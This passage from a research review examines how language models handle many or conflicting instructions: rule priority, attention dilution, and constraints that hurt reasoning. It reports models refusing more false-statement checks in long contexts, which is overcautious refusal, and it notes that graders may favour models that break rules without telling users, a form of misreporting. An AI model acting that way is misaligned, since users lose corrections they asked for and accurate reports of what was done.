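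Anand and Chattaraj blame all four failures on the choice of JSON, but only two were unavoidable, so the best possible answer would have obeyed six of the eight instructions. A JSON answer has no place for a separate closing line or a heading of the required kind. The program checked the title by counting the words in the first line, so an opening brace alone on that line should have passed. JSON also allows lowercase throughout, so the model could have avoided the capital letter that caused the fourth failure.

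### Why another benchmark found almost no conflict

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. One reason her result differs from Anand and Chattaraj's is that she screened her prompts. Her program never combined JSON with any of 12 other rules, such as a bulleted list or a set number of sentences, so she never tested models on the contradictions central to Anand and Chattaraj's map.

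The two sets also contain different kinds of rules. Many of Anand and Chattaraj's instructions require a visible part of the answer, such as a heading, a labelled line or a list, and these parts compete for space and position. Vasileva's set has more rules about properties of ordinary prose, such as its letters, word lengths and sentence lengths, and one text can have many such properties at once.

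The two papers also measure different things. Vasileva's coefficient for shared failures, φ, uses only prompts that contain both rules. Suppose a model always obeys the demand for JSON and breaks the title rule only when the prompt also demands JSON, but does so every time. The outcomes on these prompts never vary, so φ cannot show a link between them, while the interaction formula gives −1 because it compares the pair with each rule alone. Failures can therefore be nearly independent even when one rule makes another much harder to obey.

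### Which rule the model gives up

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could fully satisfy, to see which rules models would still follow. Of these, 55 were designed to test particular rules, usually two that directly contradicted each other. The other 389 contained larger sets of rules that could not all be followed at once. Across 15 models, answers met 28% of the individual rules.

When two rules directly contradicted each other, the models were consistent about which one they kept. When told to include "telephone" and avoid the letter "e", they nearly always used the word. When told to give whole numbers but not use digits, they left the numbers out. Vasileva concludes that models follow instructions to include something concrete over instructions to avoid something abstract, and follow prohibitions over requirements.

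A simpler explanation fits the same data. In each conflict below, models followed the rule that they obeyed more often when it was the only constraint in a prompt.

| Rule that survived more often | Alone | In conflict | Rule that gave way | Alone | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | 98% | 73–100% | Forbidden letter | 47% | 0–7% |
| No digits | 99% | 84–91% | Whole numbers with a given sum | 49% | 0% |
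| Alternating long and short sentences | 87% | 56% | Sentence lengths that change in one direction | 52% | 7% |
| Puzzle about the order of animals | 65% | 33% | Forbidden letter "r" | 47% | 7% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | 86% | 62% | No repeated words | 47% | 2% |

For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep a rule they have already put work into. In the puzzle, every animal's name contained an "r", so a model that solved it had to break the ban on that letter. But the rules the models kept were also easier for them to begin with, and each row is based on only three prompts. We can't tell whether the models preferred these rules or just found them easier without testing pairs of rules that are equally easy alone.

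The same order held when Vasileva hid the contradiction between required words and a forbidden letter among two to six compatible rules. Models included the required words in 82–89% of cases and avoided the forbidden letter in at most 4%. In the 389 prompts with larger sets of rules that could not all be met, models kept a ban on a single word at least 90% of the time and hit an exact word count 2–7% of the time. If the Panama prompt became impossible, models would probably break the 150-word limit first, but this would show only that the limit is hard to meet, not that they had decided the facts matter more.

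### Telling the user

Users can accept a broken rule more easily if the model tells them about it. OpenAI (2025) asks for this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. If a model cannot follow an instruction, it should say so and then try to follow the rest, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

Automatic grading gives no credit for disclosing that an instruction was not followed. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, an answer that ended with "I could not add the heading because you asked for JSON" would score no better on the heading, and the note would make the JSON invalid. A note also counts towards a 50-word limit. Developers who train or select models on such scores could therefore favour models that fail to follow instructions without saying so, although neither benchmark tests for that effect.

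Anand and Chattaraj propose that a separate program look for pairs of instructions that can't both be followed before the model starts writing, drop the less important instruction in each pair and report the omission. This would work for pairs on a known list. It would miss the Isthmian Canal Commission conflict, which appears only when someone compares the rules with the facts.

### Whose instruction comes first

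Instructions in one prompt may come from different people. A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, and the product's users add their own. If the company limits answers to 100 words and a user asks for 150, the model needs a rule for choosing between them.

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even an implied wish can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

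To apply the ranking, the model gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards those that conflict with a higher level, those that a later message at the same level replaces, and those that look like mistakes. In the example, the model follows the company's 100-word limit. If the same user asks for 150 words and then, in a new message, for 100, the model follows the later request.

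Quoted text and tool output have no authority of their own, but a draft may contain sentences that look like instructions. If the Panama draft includes an old note reading "do not change any dates", the model should treat the note as part of the material. The user can make this easier by marking where the draft begins and ends, since under the 2025 Spec unquoted plain text in a user's message can be a source of instructions.

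OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and working with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

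In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz welcomed a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the five values often conflict with one another, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

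Models may fall short of the intended behaviour that a specification describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", an admission also found in the 2025 version. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presented tests of how closely models follow the spec. Anand and Chattaraj tested conflicts between rules of equal standing, as did Vasileva, so their results do not bear on the ranking.

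### Two demands from the same person

In the Panama prompt, the user asks for corrected facts and exactly 150 words. Both instructions come from the same user, so they have the same rank. They also come in the same message, so the rule that a later message replaces an earlier one doesn't resolve the conflict.

A 150-word limit and a request to correct the facts are compatible when the draft has a single wrong date, because the correction fits within the limit. They conflict if the draft contains 30 claims with dates and the user wants every one kept and corrected. The model can then exceed the limit, leave out some of the claims, or compress them until they become misleading. Ranking developers above users does not help it choose among these options.

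The model has to infer what the user would prefer, which depends on what the text is for. Someone writing a newsletter would probably accept 165 words to keep a correction, while someone filling in an online form that cuts off text after the limit would rather lose a minor claim. The prompt may give no hint of the text's purpose. The revised Spec, in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what the user "really" wants. This suggests that a model that notices the conflict should ask a question, or make a choice and state it.

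The user can say in advance which instruction takes priority, with a sentence such as "If you can't do both, go over the word limit and tell me." This gives the model information that the prompt would otherwise lack, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works. Anand and Chattaraj raised compliance in the two weaker models with an instruction compiler that rewrites prompts and adds notes about which rule takes priority, but they did not test the notes separately from the other changes.

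## What is known about attention inside the model

A model that follows a rule given alone can break it in a prompt with many other instructions, and compliance rates don't explain why. A common explanation is attention dilution, the idea that each passage receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the prompt grows. The arithmetic is sound, but dilution explains failures with very long texts better than failures with short ones.

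### How a share of attention shrinks

A model contains many attention heads, each of which carries out the attention calculation separately. A function called softmax converts a head's scores into weights. If the scores of the n tokens so far are s_1 to s_n, the weight of token i is

weight(i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)).

One token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose that one token is relevant and that its score exceeds those of the n − 1 others by Δ. If the others all have the same score s, the relevant token's weight is e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + (n − 1)e^s). Dividing top and bottom by e^s gives

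w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

When Δ is 5, e^Δ is about 148. In a text of 100 tokens, the relevant token gets 148/(148 + 99), or 0.60 of the attention. In a text of 10,000 tokens it gets about 0.015, although its lead over each competitor is the same. Solving for Δ shows what it would take to prevent this:

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

For a fixed weight w, the second term is constant, so Δ has to grow like ln n. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by about 2.3.

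| Tokens in the text (n) | Weight when Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.9 |

The Panama prompt and its answer come to roughly 1,000 tokens.

This toy case has one head, but real models have hundreds, spread over many layers, and a passage that gets little attention from one head may get most of another's. Information from earlier tokens can also travel through later ones. In real models, competing tokens don't have equal scores, and training can make a head score the right token much higher than the others.

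In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, close to the Δ of 5 used above, but it ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across the smaller model's heads. In the toy formula with 4,000 tokens, a lead of 5.7 gives the top token 7% of the weight, and a lead of 14.8 gives it over 99%.

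### The proof and the proposed fixes

Veličković and colleagues proved that this dispersion of attention is unavoidable in a standard model if the text is long enough. Such a model has a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, so its attention scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token in a text of n tokens can get a weight above e^δ/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

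A small network with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, but fell to 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

The proof doesn't specify how long a text must be for its result to hold. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, derived a related limit on how much a prompt can influence later text, then checked it against a small trained model, Pythia-160m. The typical gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 or 18 in the first three layers and larger in deeper ones. With gaps that size, the limit is uninformative for any length of text the model can read.

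The most common fix is to enlarge the gaps between scores as the text grows. Nakanishi's *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies every score by s log n, where s is an adjustable constant. In the toy case, the relevant token then keeps its weight at any length as long as sΔ is at least 1. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* and found that log n is the critical rate. Weaker scaling makes the tokens' representations alike, while stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself. They note that YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and the Qwen models already scale attention, so a formula with a fixed Δ describes such models poorly. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor for the whole model is not enough because heads need different amounts of sharpening.

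Other proposals exclude some tokens from attention entirely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. How far a token must outscore the others then no longer depends on the length of the text, provided the number of relevant tokens stays fixed. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax doesn't disperse if it covers only the k highest scores, but the relevant token must be among those k to receive any attention.

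Veličković and colleagues tried a fix that sharpens a head's attention when it is spread too widely. With 1,024 items, it raised the small network's accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Sharpening can't help much when the wrong item has the highest score.

### Dilution and behaviour

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) connects dilution to wrong answers. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a question. On a set of web search queries, it chose correctly 95.8% of the time from 500 documents and 0.2% of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model begins to select its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong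 documents had largely replaced material from the right one.

They then let only the 256 highest-scoring documents through to the later layers, which raised accuracy from 18.8% to 38.2% with 5,000 documents and from 0.2% to 18.8% with 10,000. Scaling the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents brought accuracy with 10,000 documents to roughly 17%. This is good evidence that dilution caused some of the errors.

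Attention dilution did not cause most of the language model's errors. A conventional search model, which compares each document with the question separately, saw its score fall from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. Its documents don't compete for attention, so its score must have fallen because more similar documents could be mistaken for the right one. Dilution explains the language model's additional drop, from about 20% to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, only slightly further than the conventional model, so its fall alone is little evidence of dilution.

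Xiang studied how an instruction's influence fades as an answer grows. Xiang gave models of up to 1.5 billion parameters two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then measured how much the models' internal states still differed. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At ten times the distance, about 20% to 28% of the difference remained. Raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution of attention stopped the decay in models at an early stage of training.

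Trained models lost information from their prompts faster than untrained ones with the same design, so dilution alone doesn't determine the rate of loss. Xiang found that training suppresses the mechanism by which later tokens pass on information from the prompt.

In ordinary use, a model can also follow an instruction by drawing on what it has already written. If it has begun the Panama text in a friendly tone, it can take the tone from its own sentences. Those sentences don't show that the word "canal" is banned, so the model probably depends more on the prompt to follow that instruction.

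### What happens with very long texts

Eliav reports the findings of two studies of long prompts. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models in six families retrieved facts best from the start and end of a text and worst from the middle. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong and colleagues tested 18 commercial models on 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found none that was reliable over its whole context window.

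In a second experiment, Eliav took the five models from the study of 10 to 160 rules and tested them on texts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. The texts described fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. A program wrote the same facts in four formats: plain lines, markdown (headings and bullet points), prose and tables.

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98–100% of the facts in every format. Eliav drew the facts from points 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through the text, so these models had no noticeable weakness in the middle at those lengths. Clear losses appeared at 128,000 tokens, where Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82–87% of the facts in three formats but only 38% from plain lines. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 87% from plain lines and 67% from markdown or prose, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed above 93%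 in every format.

Length alone can't account for this pattern, because Claude Haiku did worst with plain lines, which were the shortest version of the text. They took about 94,000 tokens, while the other versions took 114,000 to 128,000.

Eliav also asked about details that the text never gave, and no model invented one in 5,760 responses. But declining was the correct response, so a model that declined every question would also have scored perfectly. Other questions asked the model to confirm a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star. The models rarely agreed, at most 8.3% of the time for any combination of model, length and format, but they increasingly refused to answer.

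| Share of false-statement questions refused | 2k tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Eliav describes this as a rise towards each model's limit, though the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini go down as well as up. Lost facts don't fully explain the refusals, because at 64,000 tokens Claude Haiku answered direct questions almost perfectly but refused 70% of those with a false statement. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained models to abstain when unsure, but did not test this. A model asked to check a long document may therefore decline to correct an error it could have found.

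### Why length does not explain a ten-rule prompt

Ten short rules add perhaps 150 tokens to a prompt. If a head could score a token at most 5 above every other token, that token would get at most 13% of the head's attention in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.2% in a 64,000-token one. Eliav's models recalled nearly everything at 64,000 tokens, so they must either produce larger score gaps or work with small attention weights. The same models usually broke at least one rule when given 40 in a much shorter prompt.

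Recalling a fact differs from obeying a rule such as a ban on a word, because a model can look for the fact when it needs it, while the ban applies throughout the answer. The comparison therefore shows that length alone is not a sufficient explanation, but rules might still compete with one another for attention.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) proposes this kind of competition to explain why a reasoning method that worked in a 10-line prompt failed in a 60-line one. It cites *Lost in the Middle* as evidence that models pay less attention to the middle of a prompt, although that study measured fact retrieval, not attention. The paper's observations also allow another explanation. The model still carried out the reasoning method, so it had not lost the instruction. The longer prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and use at most 30 words, which could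 make the model commit to an answer before reasoning.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, controlled for length. They took maths problems that a model had solved and either added constraints or reworded the problems to be equally long without changing their meaning. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell to 89% with the constraints and 95% with the longer wording. The second loss is about half the size of the first, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The rewording is a more likely cause of that loss than diluted attention, since a few dozen extra tokens change the attention weights very little.

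### Too much attention to the rules, or too little

Two studies that measured attention to constraints seem to contradict each other. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links failure to too little attention, while Qi and colleagues link it to too much.

Li and colleagues compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the compliance of 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON and handle rare letters. It hurt when a model focused on the content and violated a simple limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule.

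On IFEval, which has one to three constraints per prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%. With ten constraints, however, Harada and colleagues found that R1 scored well above V3. Reasoning may help more when a prompt has more constraints.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues marked the words in each prompt that stated a constraint and averaged the attention weight on those words over all heads while the model wrote its answer. In most cases the weight was lower after reasoning. They plot the drop by layer for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, the weight fell further when reasoning hurt compliance than when it helped, mainly in the early and middle layers.

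Some of this drop occurs because the reasoning adds text that competes with the prompt for attention. But Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance, so the extra length probably didn't reduce compliance.

They also tried four remedies. The most consistent was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that decides when the model should reason. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the model's score without reasoning. Having models review their answers helped 11 of 14 on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on a harder test with interlocking instructions. None of the remedies acted on attention directly, so the results don't show whether attention was the cause.

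Qi and colleagues looked instead at whether models still solved maths problems when the prompt also contained constraints. Their Constraint Attention Score works as follows:

1. At each step, take the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention.
2. Find the fraction of those tokens that belong to the constraints.
3. Divide it by the constraints' share of the whole text.
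4. Average the result over all heads in the last four layers.

One measure of attention to constraints divides their share of the most-attended tokens by their share of the text. If constraints make up 10% of the text and 20% of the most-attended tokens, the score is 2. A score of 1 means that they appear among those tokens as often as their length would predict. Across seven models, answers with the wrong solution had higher scores than those with the correct one at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

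Both findings can be true because Li and colleagues measured lost compliance, while Qi and colleagues measured lost task accuracy. With the Panama prompt, a model that attends closely to the rules might meet the word limit but overlook the wrong date, while one that attends to the history might catch the date but exceed the limit. Such a trade-off is plausible because attention weights sum to one, but neither study tracked both failures in the same answers.

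The two measures also respond differently to answer length. As an answer grows, the average weight on each constraint word tends to fall. The constraints' share of the text also falls. Qi and colleagues divide by that share, so their score rises if heads keep selecting the same proportion of constraint tokens. If failed answers tend to be longer, this could explain some of the apparent disagreement. The studies also cover different layers. Qi and colleagues looked at the last layers, while Li and colleagues found the clearest differences in other layers.

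### Why attention weights do not prove a cause

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what the head takes from it or how other parts of the model use the result. Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy, partly for this reason. Trained models often give a lot of weight to the first token, which carries almost nothing specific to the prompt. Small weights can also matter. When Gollapudi and colleagues scaled the scores for 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to roughly 17%, although the right document still got only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they examined.

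*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment with several kinds of message inserted while a model was failing. Only one message affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the one that drew the most attention.

Even if the correlation is reliable, mistakes could be causing the attention to the instructions, rather than the reverse. A model that has made a mistake in a maths problem may attend to the instructions again because its reasoning has failed. Qi and colleagues' data fit this explanation as well as the one in which the constraints distracted the model.

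Experiments that change attention provide stronger evidence. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 70 to 305 tokens. Blocking attention from the answer options to the text lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points. So attention can strongly affect accuracy in a short prompt, though blocking it completely is much more drastic than diluting it.

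Other researchers have increased attention to instructions while a model writes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three such methods. In selected heads, PASTA reduces the attention weight of everything except the instructions. SpotLight acts only when the instructions' share of attention falls below a target. InstABoost, the paper's own method, adds a fixed amount to the instructions' attention scores in every head. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports that SpotLight improved compliance on four tasks in seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, without making the text worse. Xiang also raised compliance with a mild boost, but the models began to repeat the instructions in their answers.

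These results show that more attention to instructions can improve compliance, but not that too little attention caused the original failures, since the extra attention could also make up for some other weakness. Boosting all the instructions together also doesn't help a model choose between two that conflict.

A boost also takes attention from the rest of the text. If a head gives the instructions 5% of its attention, adding 1 to each of their scores raises that to 12.5% and lowers the total for all other text, including the user's draft, from 95% to 87.5%. Boosting could also test Qi and colleagues' explanation. If too much attention to constraints causes wrong solutions, boosting it should cause more errors on problems that a model still solves. If the model attends back to the constraints only after going wrong, a modest boost should make little difference to its accuracy.

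## How rules about form affect reasoning

Researchers can test whether constraints cause wrong answers more directly by comparing how many problems a model solves with and without them than by examining attention weights, which can't show this. Some of these comparisons report that models lose a third or more of their correct answers under constraints, but part of those losses comes from the researchers' choice of problems, baselines or token limits.

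### Constraints the model had already met

A constraint can make a problem harder in itself, as when a limit of 20 words leaves no room for the working. Qi and colleagues avoided this by taking constraints from the model's own correct answers:

1. Give the model a problem without constraints, and keep the problem only if the model solves it.
2. Turn five properties of the correct answer into constraints, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure.
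3. Add the five constraints to the problem in random order and run the model again.

Programs extracted the length and keyword constraints, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the other three. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 matched the answers they came from. The model had therefore already shown that it could solve the problem and meet the constraints in one answer. The measure, which they call SustainScore, is the share of these problems that the model solves again:

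SustainScore = (problems solved again with the constraints) / (problems solved without them).

They tested 21 models on maths, on questions that require linking several facts, and on programming. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Maths | Linked facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
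| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average. The seven models with 32 to 72 billion parameters averaged between 65% and 82%.

In a separate test, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords while solving maths problems. They obeyed over 94% of the keyword constraints on average but still solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

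Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found two main types of error. In the first, the reasoning goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In the second, the solution is right but the answer breaks a requirement of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a given name and use the word "close" in a function or variable name. It added the word to the required function name, so any test that calls the function by its original name will fail. On the maths problems, models that answer directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reason at length first more often broke a requirement.

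### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

SustainScore is measured only on problems that the model has just solved, so a repeat test can only show losses. Suppose a model reliably solves 80 of 100 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. It solves about 90 on the first run. If it retries those 90, it solves the 80 reliable ones and about half of the other ten, or 85 in all. Its score is 94% even though the task has not changed.

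Qi and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely next token, so an identical prompt would usually produce the same answer. But any change to the prompt can change whether the model gets a borderline problem right. The longer wordings they used to control for prompt length also measure this instability. The table shows the loss in percentage points for each of the six models they tested.

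| Model | Loss after rewording | Loss with five constraints | First loss as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 13.5 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 12.8 | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 4.3 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8 | 9.7 | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.1 | 10.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 8.7 | 52% |

Rewording alone therefore produced between 20% and 70% of the reported loss. The rest, about 3 to 8 points in these models, is probably a real effect of the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3.3 points in maths with all five constraints, no more than most of the smaller models lost from rewording alone.

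The number of constraints mattered little in maths. The 15 smaller models kept an average of 87% of their correct solutions with five constraints, and 88% to 90% with one, depending on its type. Instability would produce this pattern, since one change to the prompt is enough to make a model fail a problem it could barely solve. In programming, the same models kept 70% to 87% with one constraint and 64% with five, so the harm from each constraint added up.

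The rewording test covered only maths, where losses were smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially solved 45% of the questions about linked facts, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky. Nobody has measured how much of its 15-point loss on them would occur without any constraints.

Qi and colleagues tried to remove the loss by putting the constraints first, by telling the model that a correct solution mattered most, and by telling it to think before writing an answer that met the constraints. None of these changes helped consistently, and the last one lowered GLM-Z1-32B's score from 90% to 78%.

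### A formatting rule beside a second task

Mittal added arithmetic problems, trivia, multiple-choice questions and news articles to prompts that paired a small writing task with one formatting rule. The table shows the share of answers that obeyed the rule.

| Added to the prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| A trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
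| A multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 82.4% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| A news article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance fell by 1 to 21 points in every case, but it did not fall steadily as the number of problems grew. Only o4-mini did worst with three problems, and Llama did better with five than with one.

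Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other models, but did not reduce compliance with bans on particular words. Each of these figures comes from six prompts run three times, so the exact sizes mean little. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every token, but has to retain the instruction about a closing phrase until the end of the answer.

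Another explanation is that the models applied the rule only to the first task. In one prompt, the user asks for a rap that ends with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then adds a request to summarize an article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it, as many people would. In another, the user asks for three dog names as bullet points and adds a sum about balloons. The model listed three names, then used more bullets to work out the sum, and the program marked the answer wrong for having seven bullets. Mittal examined 187 answers that got the added task right but broke a rule the model had obeyed before. By Mittal's descriptions, 169 of these answers, in four of the five failure types, obeyed the rule in one part but not in another. A user who wants a rule to cover the whole reply should therefore say so explicitly.

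### What a reminder does

Mittal also tried putting the rule under a heading in capitals and ending the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, which was often higher than when the prompt had no added task.

The reminder probably didn't cause most of the improvement. The new prompt also dropped the original writing task and kept only its formatting rule, so the model had one task instead of two and it was clear which part the rule covered. With one arithmetic problem, the average answer shrank from 624 tokens to 317.

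In a second experiment, Mittal tested the closing reminder on its own by combining one, two, three or five rules with up to three arithmetic problems and adding the reminder to half of the prompts. Joint compliance rose by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20 across the combinations, each of which had only ten prompts. A reminder is easy to add, but these results give little reason to expect a large benefit from it.

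The same experiment showed the usual decline in joint compliance as the number of rules grew. From one rule to five, it fell from 99% to 48% for o4-mini, from 93% to 62% for DeepSeek and from 100% to 83% for Llama. In all three models, joint compliance was 15 to 22 percentage points lower when prompts combined a word count with a set number of bullet points than for the average pair of rules.

### The fall from 93% to 27%

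Mittal's best-known result is that o4-mini's score fell from 93% to 27% with a formatting rule. This comparison changes from single problems to sets of three, and its 93% baseline is an average over trivia, multiple-choice questions and single arithmetic problems. Even the smaller drop, to 86% on single arithmetic problems, therefore compares an average over three tasks with a score on one. DeepSeek scored 92% on trivia with a rule and averaged 88% across the three tasks without one, so the same kind of comparison could make the rule seem helpful even if it wasn't.

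| Arithmetic problems, with a rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Three | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

Mittal suggests that o4-mini devoted reasoning to the format instead of the arithmetic, but this explanation doesn't account for why the model did better with five problems than with three.

The scoring method may have contributed to this result. Mittal's arithmetic scoring checks only the last number in a response, so it can check at most one of three answers. o4-mini also had to fit its hidden reasoning and visible answer into 2,048 tokens, so it may have run out of space. Neither limitation obviously affects prompts with three problems more than those with five. The result is an anomaly and not good evidence that one formatting rule can destroy a model's arithmetic. The experiment needs a rerun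 with a proper baseline.

### Answers in JSON, and what comes first

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that such formats damaged reasoning in models of that time. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text and 49% in JSON with prescribed fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

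Some of these losses had causes other than weaker reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and Tam and colleagues report that a program could not parse 60% of its JSON answers to the arithmetic problems. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model writes from left to right, it had to give an answer before working it out.

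The effect also depended on the task. When models had to pick from a list, such as one of 49 possible diseases, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that this was because JSON mode narrowed the choice to valid answers.

### The request or the restriction

Software can enforce a format by restricted decoding. At each step, it blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. Many researchers blamed restricted decoding for the loss of accuracy, because it can force the model away from the text it would otherwise write. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that restricted decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that involve writing text.

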